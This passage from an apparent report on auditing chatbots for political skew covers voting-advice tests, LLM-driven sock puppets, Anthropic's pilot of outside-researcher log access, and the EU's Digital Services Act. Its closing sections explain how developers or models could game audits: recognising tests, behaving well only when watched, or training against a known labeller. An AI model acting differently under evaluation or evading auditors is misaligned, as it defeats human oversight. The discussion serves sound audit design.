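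This explanation is less secure than the main result. The models placed the imagined asker at 3.9 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, almost exactly the centre. A model's prediction of what the asker wants to hear may also reflect which answer it rates as correct. If the models were mainly tailoring their answers to an academic, those answers should have moved well to the right for someone else. But the shift for "an ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a postal survey was less than a tenth of the shift for the conservative.

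The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. An earlier study, *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), compared telling models "I am" a leading politician with telling them "You are" one. It tested six models on 418 policy statements from Wahl-O-Mat, a German online voting guide, and found that the two phrasings had much the same effect. In one example, when the user claimed to be Friedrich Merz, then leader of the conservatives in parliament, a model's agreement with his party rose by 8.7 percentage points. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following probably explains some of their result, but argue that it can't explain all of it.

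Either way, different people get different answers. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's political lean is a profile of its responses to different askers, not one point on a scale. GPT-5 looks left-leaning by default, but when a conservative asked, it was closer to Democrats on only about 15% of the questions. An auditor who averaged over askers could call a chatbot balanced even if it told each side what that side wanted to hear.

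### Asking chatbots how to vote

Voting advice allows a clearer comparison than political opinions, because an auditor can check whether the chatbot recommends the party whose positions best match the profile. *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes such a test before the Dutch general election in October 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked for the three best-matching parties. It compared the results with those of two established voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

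In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. The chatbots almost never put certain other parties first, including the Christian democratic CDA, even when a profile exactly matched one of those parties' views. This is better evidence of a skew than the high shares for the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, because many of the profiles might have suited those two parties.

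A single left-right score could have hidden this skew. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the right-wing PVV and 25% for the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, which would largely cancel out in an average.

Danish researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's questionnaire. Candidates make useful test cases because an auditor knows each one's party. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

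Simulated users can also help explain a skew. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment that Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki ran in the week before Japan's February 2026 election. They created 36,300 profiles with different genders, regions and views on 12 issues, and asked five models with web search to recommend a party. Changing the policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 for gender and region.

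All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning profiles, although other parties held similar positions. When the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party instead. The researchers traced the pattern to the web pages the models cited. The Communist Party's newspaper is free online, while Japan's main news outlets block AI search tools. Testing the same models without web search would probably not have revealed the pattern.

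### When the voters' views are real

Invented profiles can combine views that few people hold together. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, avoided this by using the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to that person. They compared its advice with a simple formula that scores how well a voter agrees with party j:

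Agreement with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

For each issue i, x is the voter's position on a scale from 1 to 11, z is the party's position according to political scientists, and w is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. If a voter places herself at 9 on immigration and gives it an importance of 5, a party at 7 loses 10 points. The best match is the party that loses the fewest points across all three issues.

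Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of all voters, compared with about 19% under the formula. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to voters whom the formula had matched with another party on the right.

This skew is relative to the formula, and there are other reasonable ways to match voters with parties. Gemini may have placed the parties or weighted the issues differently. If voters had followed its advice, just over half would have chosen a party closer to their own positions on these issues than the one they actually voted for, and about 12% would have chosen one further away. So a skewed adviser can still improve many people's choices, at least by this measure.

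### Tests before the 2026 US midterms

American tests have found skews in refusals and in the quality of information. AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested 12 models with simulated users who described their politics and asked whether to vote Democrat or Republican. The models refused to recommend a party in 51% of the 1,440 answers. When they recommended one, it always matched the politics the user had described.

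A chatbot that never recommends the wrong party can still be skewed if it helps one side more often. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the Democrats ten times and the Republicans never. But the project sent each prompt ten times, with randomness set as low as possible, so all ten recommendations could come from one prompt. They would then be hardly better evidence than a single answer.

In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put the same questions about voting in ten states to six models in English and Spanish for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. On ordinary questions, such as how to register or vote by post, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The Spanish answers more often left out a deadline, exception or required step.

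With 900 answers in each language, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 16 percentage points. Results for individual models are less certain, because each answered only 150 questions per language and the researchers asked each question once. GPT-5.5's gap of about 7 points could be partly luck, whereas three other models had gaps of more than 20 points. The models handled leading questions about false election claims similarly well in both languages, so the skew mainly affected practical information. The researchers chose states with changing or disputed rules, so error rates elsewhere may be lower.

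### AI agents as sock puppets

All these tests used short requests. Auditors can study a system that adapts to its users over time by running sock puppets, fake accounts that behave like ordinary users. Older sock puppets followed simple scripts, but Morosini and colleagues had GPT-4o control 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, based on census data and Pew's political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. GPT-4o received the same instructions for all 80. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Twenty accounts kept the persona's original details. In each of the other three groups of 20, the researchers changed one detail that X could see or infer: age (through the date of birth), gender (through the display name) or location (through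 the IP address).

This comparison can work even if GPT-4o imitates people imperfectly. If it plays a retired conservative badly, it does so in all four groups, so much of the error cancels out. But its behaviour must be realistic enough for X to personalise the feed as it would for a person.

On average across personas, changing the age, gender or location had no significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and joint tests also suggested real differences. The same change could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another. An audit that reported only the average would have found almost nothing. Morosini and colleagues treat the results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

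They also compared each account's personalised feed with a chronological one. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the personalised feed, while the share of left-leaning posts didn't change significantly. A chatbot has no such neutral baseline, so an auditor would have to compare accounts with each other or with an outside standard.

The same design could be used to audit chatbots, although nobody in this experiment talked to one. Agents could chat for several weeks under profiles that differ in one trait, let the chatbot build up its memory of them, and then all ask the same question. Their conversations would drift apart because each message would respond to the chatbot's last answer. The difference between the chatbot's final answers would measure the trait's total effect, including the effect of everything the chatbot had said earlier because of it. Such audits are harder to run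 than sending questions through the API. In this experiment, X locked some of the accounts, and the researchers had to imitate human browsing times to avoid detection. They also worked with a law clinic to check that the experiment was legal.

### How invented users differ from real ones

Real voters can ask chatbots for help in ways that few auditors would script. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests and sent Claude a photo of her ballot.

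The form of a request can greatly affect whether a model gives voting advice. Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% of the time in the AI Voting Advice Project, which had told the model that it could decline. But Atkinson and Saproza used the same model to advise thousands of German voters, uploading tables of 20 voters at a time and asking it to add a column of recommendations. Neither result shows how often Gemini would advise a person who asked in an ordinary chat.

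Profiles also tend to state a trait more bluntly than people do. A conservative might never mention a party but still reveal their politics through the news sources they cite or their choice of words. If a chatbot responds less strongly to such hints, a test with explicit labels will exaggerate the skew in real use. The test could instead underestimate the skew if the chatbot has learned a user's politics from months of conversation. A model playing the user may also write more clearly or give up less easily than a person would.

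Most of these tests also consist of one message and one answer, whereas the ChatGPT conversations donated to InVivoGPT averaged six exchanges. In the four-week experiment, GPT-4.1's responses to distressed users changed from week to week, which no single-message test could have shown.

In the 2025 comparison with 800 real users, the chatbots in people's own accounts recommended Tesla far less often than the bare models did. This is the best evidence of how far test conditions can mislead. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, as they tested five of their six models through an API, which may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

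Auditors can keep the wording realistic by taking real requests from a public collection such as WildChat and varying only the profile. They can also ask volunteers to submit a question from their own accounts. CyberScoop reports that a nonprofit collected nearly a thousand answers about elections from users in six swing states. In 2025, 6.9% of the answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT contained factual errors. Follow-up tests in three of the states in 2026 found no errors. Volunteers test the product that voters use, but they differ in many ways, so the auditor can't compare two otherwise identical users.

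### From test results to real traffic

A simulation shows what a chatbot does in a situation, but not how often the situation arises. To estimate prevalence, an auditor can multiply the rate in each kind of conversation by that kind's share of real use, and add up the results:

Estimated prevalence = Σ (share of real conversations × rate in simulation)

Free Systems provides some of the shares for political conversations with Claude. Nearly 50% of requests led to an explanation, more than 20% to an analysis or summary, and 3% to advice. The shares in the table are rounded, and the rates of slanted answers are invented.

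| Type of answer | Share of political conversations | Slanted answers in simulation | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Analysis or summary | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Advice | 3% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Other | 27% | 1% | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **3.2%** |

A simple average of the four rates would be 9.5%, about three times the weighted rate of 3.2%, because it gives rare advice as much weight as common explanations. Explanations account for slightly more of the slanted answers than advice does, despite their much lower rate. Audits that only ask chatbots how to vote could therefore miss most of the slanted answers. Political conversations make up about half a percent of American use of Claude, so 3.2% of them would be about 160 in every million conversations.

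The political share of conversations changes over time. Free Systems found that primaries raised it by about 20% in the states that held them, and projected a national share of 0.7% around the November election. At the rates in the table, a 0.7% share would raise slanted answers from 160 to about 220 per million conversations, even if the chatbot's behaviour stayed the same.

Auditors can also weight results by type of user. Atkinson and Saproza found that, relative to their formula, Gemini's advice was slightly worse for older voters. But in a Dutch survey described by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, only 5.9% of people aged 55 and over said they were likely to ask AI for political advice. If German voters are similar, older people's results should count for less than their share of the electorate in an estimate of real traffic. However, survey answers about future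 behaviour are a poor substitute for records of use.

The mix of askers can matter even more. Suppose a chatbot sides with Democrats on 74% of questions from people who don't reveal their politics, 89% from declared progressives and 28% from declared conservatives, all within the ranges that Törnberg and Schimmel found. If 90% of askers reveal nothing and the rest are split evenly between progressives and conservatives, the chatbot sides with Democrats 72% of the time overall. If 20% reveal nothing, 20% are progressives and 60% are conservatives, the overall rate is 49%. The second rate looks balanced, although the chatbot treats each group the same way in both cases. An auditor should therefore publish the rate for each group alongside the weighted total.

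Weighting corrects the mix of simulated conversations but doesn't make them more realistic. It assumes that the chatbot treats real people as it treated the simulated ones, and it can't account for situations the auditor never simulated, such as a user sending a photo of a ballot. The auditor also needs to know how common each simulated trait is among real users. The figures from Free Systems don't include how many users reveal their party, so an auditor would have to estimate that share from donated chats or get it from the developer's logs.

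## Can outside researchers question a company's logs?

A developer could count how many real users reveal their politics and give an auditor the number without showing anyone a conversation. Anthropic tried a similar arrangement in the spring of 2026. Three outside teams wrote questions, Anthropic ran them on its logs with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), and the teams received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic believes these are the first public studies by independent researchers of an AI company's own usage data.

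Two years earlier, in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, had urged AI companies to pilot data sharing with researchers.

### From proposal to published data

Anthropic chose the partners: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. They had expertise that Anthropic lacked, and Anthropic already knew them and trusted them to tolerate the problems of a first attempt. That was sensible for a trial, but we can't tell from the pilot how Anthropic would treat a critic it didn't know.

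Work began in February. Each team signed an agreement that let Anthropic review its work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break the usage policies, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

Each team then proposed a study and a set of facets, such as how often Claude corrected itself. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped with the wording and checked the proposals for legal risk. Anthropic says it did not steer the questions towards findings that would make it look good.

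The next step was a trial run on WildChat, where the teams could compare the results with the conversations behind them. They could then revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic ran each study on a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and paid for the runs.

Anthropic staff read every cluster description before the teams saw anything. They kept most descriptions of misuse, but redacted or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and told the teams why.

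| Team | Product studied | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai (chat) | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai (chat) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code (programming) | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only the open-ended clusters. Oxford's also leave out the badly phrased facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely.

In Stanford's study, the affected clusters were on average more than twice the usual size, but the loss is still small for most purposes. If the visible conversations split evenly between two options and every hidden one favoured the same option, the true split would be about 52 to 48. The loss matters more to someone studying whether Claude refuses some groups more readily than others, because conversations about getting around its safeguards are directly relevant to that question.

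The teams had about 60 days to analyse their results and send a first draft to Anthropic, which asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its method. In August, after the privacy audit by Imperial College, Anthropic published the exact outputs that the teams had received. Anyone can now check whether a team's conclusions follow from its clusters, but they can't check whether the clusters fit the conversations.

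### What the teams found

Stanford's team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

These findings are about users, but they suggest where a skew in Claude's answers would cause the most harm. Stanford also found that friction between users and Claude was common and often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. An auditor who treats every repeated request as a sign of bad service would therefore count some useful exchanges as failures.

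Oxford's early results are more directly about the chatbot's behaviour. When Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive, and when it refused or disagreed, they tended to push back. But users' cheerfulness may prompt Claude's warmth rather than result from it. The labeller could also create part of the link by rating both sides of a friendly conversation as warm when only one was. Oxford's study also relies on facets about behaviour and emotions, which Anthropic's 2024 tests didn't cover.

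Studies of skews often have to compare versions of a model, as METR did with Claude. METR had Claude estimate how long each programming task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with the time people actually took. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

METR also tested the estimates on tasks from an earlier study of developers, for which it knew the real completion times, and found that the estimates correlated with those times. This is a better check than asking people whether a label looks right, but estimates can correlate with the real times even if they are all twice as long. An error that is the same for every model would cancel out of the comparison. But if Claude overestimates hard tasks the most, and people give newer models harder tasks, the newer models will look faster than they are.

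These findings show that outsiders can get their own questions answered. None of them measures a systematic skew in Claude's answers, but a question about skews could go through the same procedure.

### How small a skew the design could detect

Sycophancy would be a good thing for outside researchers to look for. Suppose a team sampled 125,000 conversations before a model release and 125,000 after it. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, about 6% of conversations sought such advice, so each sample would contain about 7,400 of them. With an accurate labeller, the team could detect a rise in sycophancy from 9% of these conversations to about 10.4%. It would probably have detected the effect of an update like the GPT-4o one of April 2025.

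A political lean is harder to detect. If 0.5% of the 250,000 conversations were political, the team would have 1,250 of them, enough to detect a lean of 54%. If it counted only the 3% of those that ended in advice, it would have about 37 and could detect only a lean of 72% or more.

A larger or more selective sample would solve this. Anthropic could screen 50 million conversations and keep 250,000 political ones. About 7,500 of those would end in advice, enough to detect a lean of 51.6%. At the 2024 price of a full Clio run, the screening would cost about $24,500, which is little for the company. The bigger drawback is that a machine would search the chats of up to 50 million people for political talk.

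Even then, some skews would go undetected. A skew that affects only a small group could fall below the minimum cluster size. Anthropic also doesn't yet support studies that follow people over time, which are the natural way to test whether Claude becomes more flattering the longer someone uses it.

### What the privacy rules cost the researchers

Anthropic describes the pilot as slow by the company's standards and says it took a lot of staff time. Its researchers normally refine a question over several weeks, running it many times on real conversations. The outside teams couldn't do this because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to get their questions right on WildChat, where the conversations are more casual and creative than the real ones.

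A question that works on one set of conversations could fail on Claude's. Suppose a team asks whether the assistant took the user's side. Among short stories and image prompts, the few positive answers might all be cases of flattery. On Claude, the positive answers would also include requests for help with a complaint to a landlord, where the assistant should take the user's side. The team would see a large cluster with a name like "uncritical support for the user's position", but couldn't open any conversations to find out what had gone wrong.

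As a partial remedy, the team could run the final questions on a few thousand real chats from volunteers who had agreed to let the researchers read them, then correct the wording before the main run. Volunteers differ from other users, but their chats should resemble Claude's ordinary traffic more closely than WildChat does.

The sample also covered only people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, which better wording can't fix. A shop that builds its sales assistant on Claude uses the API, so if that assistant favoured one brand, nobody in the pilot could have detected it.

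In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports a more basic complaint from outside researchers, that AI companies publish only the usage data they want people to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real chatbot conversations. The pilot partly addresses the complaint. Outsiders chose the questions and could publish the answers, but Anthropic still drew the sample, ran the labeller and decided which clusters to release. Anthropic is now asking researchers to register their interest while it works out whether it can expand the programme, though it has no obligation to do so.

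### Access under the Digital Services Act

The newspapers suing OpenAI obtained 20 million conversations through the courts, but a lawsuit is a poor way to get research data because it requires a legal claim.

The European Union has a law meant for this purpose, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the act on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

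OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which include harm to elections, to minors and to users' mental well-being. A political lean could count as a risk to elections, and sycophancy as a risk to mental well-being. An independent auditor must examine the company at least once a year, and OpenAI must respond to the auditor's recommendations. If it breaks the rules, it can be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

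*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains two rights that the act also gives researchers. Under Article 40(4), researchers who have passed a vetting process can request data to study systemic risks or to test whether a company's remedies work. Under Article 40(12), researchers without that status, including those at nonprofits, can get publicly accessible data. Article 40(12) is much less useful for studying chatbots than social networks, because almost every chatbot conversation is private, while much of what people post on social networks is public. Anyone looking for skews in real chats would therefore need access under Article 40(4).

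Researchers already use Article 40(4) to study AI products. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, is using it to find out whether the AI summaries in Google's search results draw readers away from news sites.

However, the designation may leave most conversations largely uncovered, according to a Politico report cited by Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. The act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for, which is where a political skew would matter most.

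Lawyers can argue this either way. The act requires a company to assess its service and any "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. The Commission's reasoning also allows a broad reading. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to people's prompts, "including by searching the web". But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which looks like a precedent for excluding private conversations.

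The outcome determines which skews an auditor could investigate. Even a narrow reading would cover a skew caused by the web pages ChatGPT retrieves, like the one towards the Japanese Communist Party in Hall and Miyazaki's test. But it would probably miss most of the flattery of April 2025, because people were talking about themselves and didn't need a web search.

Outside researchers could more easily test for a skew towards advertisers. OpenAI announced in the summer that it would sell advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, and the act will require it to publish a repository of them. An auditor could use this list to pick brands that advertise and similar brands that don't, then test with simulated users, rather than private chats, whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers favour the advertisers.

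No researcher has yet used these rules to request ChatGPT's data, since the duties don't begin until January. Until the first requests are decided, it won't be clear whether OpenAI must provide conversations or only totals. Totals alone would leave researchers with the same blind spot as Anthropic's partners. The Commission's August decision covers only ChatGPT, so it gives nobody a right to query Claude's logs.

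### The auditors due by 31 December

American companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

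None of these commitments mentions everyday conversations or access to logs. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against unintended system access among the accord's aims, but these concern security and have little to do with what chatbots tell people. An auditor could perhaps treat some skews as safety problems, such as a tendency to encourage people who stop taking their medication. A slight preference for one political party or laptop brand would be much harder to classify that way.

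The accord covers several companies, including Anthropic, whose chatbots the Commission's August decision leaves out. Each company's contract with its auditor could give the auditor the right to ask its own questions about a random sample of chats, as Stanford, Oxford and METR did. Anthropic already has the tool and the procedure for this, so it could act before the deadline.

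## Can the developer, the chatbot or an outsider game the audit?

An auditor under contract would still depend on the company for the conversations, the labeller and the chatbot that answers the test questions, and the company could distort any of them. The chatbot may behave differently when it recognises a test. Outsiders can also plant conversations that make a pattern appear.

### Precedents from cars and social networks

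Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software detected tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These clues worked because the official test followed a fixed procedure. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

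A developer may be able to recognise an audit of its chatbot if the requests come from new accounts, arrive in hundreds of near-identical pairs, or repeat a public questionnaire word for word. It could then send those requests to a balanced version of the model and give everyone else the skewed one.

Meta influenced a test without giving false answers. Its Ad Library is a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents reviewed by Reuters (2025), Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify its advertisers, and knew that Japanese regulators searched the library for scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. In one week they found fewer than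 100 such ads, and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta used the tactic in other countries.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing the ads was not misleading, because the company deleted them from its platforms as well as from its ad library. The deletions helped users, but regulators had treated their searches as a sample of all the advertising on the platforms, and the sample no longer represented the rest. A developer could do the same by correcting its chatbot's answers to well-known test questions. Each correction would improve the chatbot, but the test would no longer measure the skew in other conversations.

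Facebook (now Meta) also gave researchers badly incomplete data, apparently by accident. The data covered how people interacted with links, but left out US users with no detectable political leanings, who made up about half of all US users. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that researchers had used the data for two years before Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published separately. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected version. The error had made Facebook look worse, so deliberate deception seems unlikely.

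None of this is evidence against any chatbot developer. But an auditor has to plan for ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate evasion.

### Choosing among honest results

A developer can also mislead by publishing only some of its results. Suppose a chatbot favours A in 52% of relevant answers, and the developer tries ten reasonable wordings of the labeller's question, each on a new sample of 2,000 answers. Even if all ten wordings work equally well, the results will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The lowest of the ten will be about 50.3% on average. If the developer publishes only that one, the chatbot will seem to have almost no skew, even though every step was accurate.

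A developer can game the audit without intending to deceive if its staff keep rewording a question until the result looks right. Anthropic's weeks of trial runs, for example, help its researchers find clear wording but also give them many results to choose from. The outside teams in its pilot had to finalise their questions using public chats first, which kept them from picking a favourable result.

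Fixing the questions, the sampling dates and the labeller in advance removes most of this freedom. This works best if the developer must also list every run, including abandoned ones, because otherwise it can try the questions privately first. The developer should also report how much it withholds, as Anthropic did when it redacted clusters in the pilot.

The choice of labeller matters just as much. A labeller that catches 45% of flattering answers will flag about half as many as one that catches 90%, if neither raises false alarms. To avoid relying on the developer's choice, the auditor can pick a downloadable model for the developer to run on its own machines. The auditor should keep this choice secret until the developer has finished training the chatbot, because a developer that knew the labeller could train the chatbot to give answers that labeller doesn't flag.

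### When the chatbot recognises the test

A chatbot may behave differently in a test even if its developer never intended that. During evaluations, the output of some leading models has included suspicions that they were being tested. This doesn't prove that the models changed their answers, but an auditor can no longer assume that a model answers a test as it would in ordinary use.

Political questionnaires are especially easy for models to recognise. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was asking, and often gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. An explicit introduction from an academic auditor barely changed their answers, but this isn't reassuring, because the models may have recognised the questionnaire as a test even without the introduction.

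Auditors can make the test harder for the chatbot and the developer to recognise by using ordinary consumer accounts, taking their wording from real requests and spreading the questions over several weeks. This is slower than using the API, and the company may lock the accounts, as X did with some of the sock puppets. To check the disguise, an auditor can mix the test requests with real ones and ask a model to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the disguise is probably good, although the model may detect differences that don't show in its answers.

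Logs avoid this problem because the users in them were not testing anything. But the developer controls the logs, which is a good reason to also use simulated users in a test the auditor controls.

### What a limited number of questions can establish

A developer can also behave well during an audit and replace the model afterwards. Most theory on this concerns programs that answer yes or no, such as software that approves loans, but it also applies to a chatbot that recommends one of two laptops, the Birch or the Alder. Suppose there are only 10,000 possible requests, 5,000 from women and 5,000 from men, and the chatbot always answers the same request the same way. It recommends the Birch to half of each group. An auditor checks 500 random requests from each group and correctly finds no gap.

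The developer then installs a new model. The auditor could repeat the 1,000 questions, so the new model has to answer those as before, but it can answer the other 9,000 in any way. If it recommends the Birch to all the remaining women and none of the remaining men, 95% of women and 5% of men will get the Birch. The gap would grow from zero to 90 percentage points, and repeating the audit questions wouldn't reveal it.

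Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, defined what it would take to rule this out. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model that gives the same answers to the audit questions:

|μ(h′) − m| ≤ ε for every h′ in H that agrees with h on S

Here h is the audited model, h′ is a possible replacement, H is the set of models the developer might use, and S is the set of audit questions. μ is the gap between the groups, m is the auditor's estimate of it, and ε is the permitted error (not the privacy budget).

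This is possible if H contains only simple models. Suppose a loan program approves everyone above a certain income. An auditor with a list of 10,000 applicants, sorted by income, can find the cut-off with about 14 questions by repeatedly halving the range. All the other answers follow from the cut-off, so the company can't change them without contradicting the audit.

For more flexible models, the advantage of well-chosen questions disappears. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. They also give a formula for the range of gaps that an audit leaves possible:

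range = 2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

In the laptop example, the auditor checked 10% of each group, so the range is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the gap could be anywhere from 90 points in favour of men to 90 points in favour of women. In tests with four types of model, those that could fit more patterns generally left more room for manipulation. The researchers argue that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions and record answers.

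An auditor could instead try to guess which answers the company would want to change, and check only those. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much this helps. The company can still increase the gap by at least:

(N − B) / s

N is the number of answers worth changing, B is the number the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. To create a gap in favour of women, the developer would change the answers of the 2,500 women who don't get the Birch and the 2,500 men who do. With 1,000 checks, the gap could still reach (5,000 − 1,000) / 5,000, or 80 points. These checks also couldn't measure the current gap, because they would cover only women who get the Alder and men who get the Birch. Verma and colleagues show that the developer has more room to manipulate if the audit must also measure the current gap accurately.

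These are worst cases, and no real developer would have a reason to create a gap of 90 points. But a chatbot can receive a practically unlimited number of requests, so any audit covers almost none of them. A random audit can accurately measure a skew in the current model, but it guarantees almost nothing about the next one. The best remedy is to repeat the audit at unannounced times with new random questions. The developer then can't pass by preserving the model's answers to the old questions, and a skewed model risks detection for as long as it stays in use.

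### Keeping the questions secret

Unannounced audits also make it harder for a company to give the auditor special answers. This kind of cheating takes very little effort. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an audit of 400 requests, 200 from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of disparity, because each answer counts for half a point.

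The auditor could compare the company's answers with reference data, such as a set of cases with known correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows the reference data, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Keeping the data secret helps, but doesn't always stop the company from hiding unfairness. In experiments with employment records and photos of celebrities, companies could hide disparities of 10 to 20 points. Even with up to 5,000 cases, the amount they could hide fell to zero in only one of the four tests, recognising smiles. Honest models disagree more on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate larger differences.

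A set of correct answers would make a poor reference, because people often disagree about what a chatbot should have answered. It would be better to compare against the answers the same chatbot gives through ordinary accounts. The questions should not come straight from a public collection such as WildChat, because the developer has access to it too.

An auditor can keep the questions secret during the audit and still prove that they were fixed beforehand. Before the audit, the auditor publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. After the audit, the auditor publishes the questions, and anyone can check that they match the code.

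Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger form of secrecy for audits that need the company's cooperation. The company first answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers with a fingerprint. The auditor then retrieves a random subset using private information retrieval, an encryption technique that hides from a database's operator which entries someone looks up. The company doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, so it has to change many more of them to be confident of passing.

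The auditor also includes a few check questions whose true answers are already known. The chance that they expose the company is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

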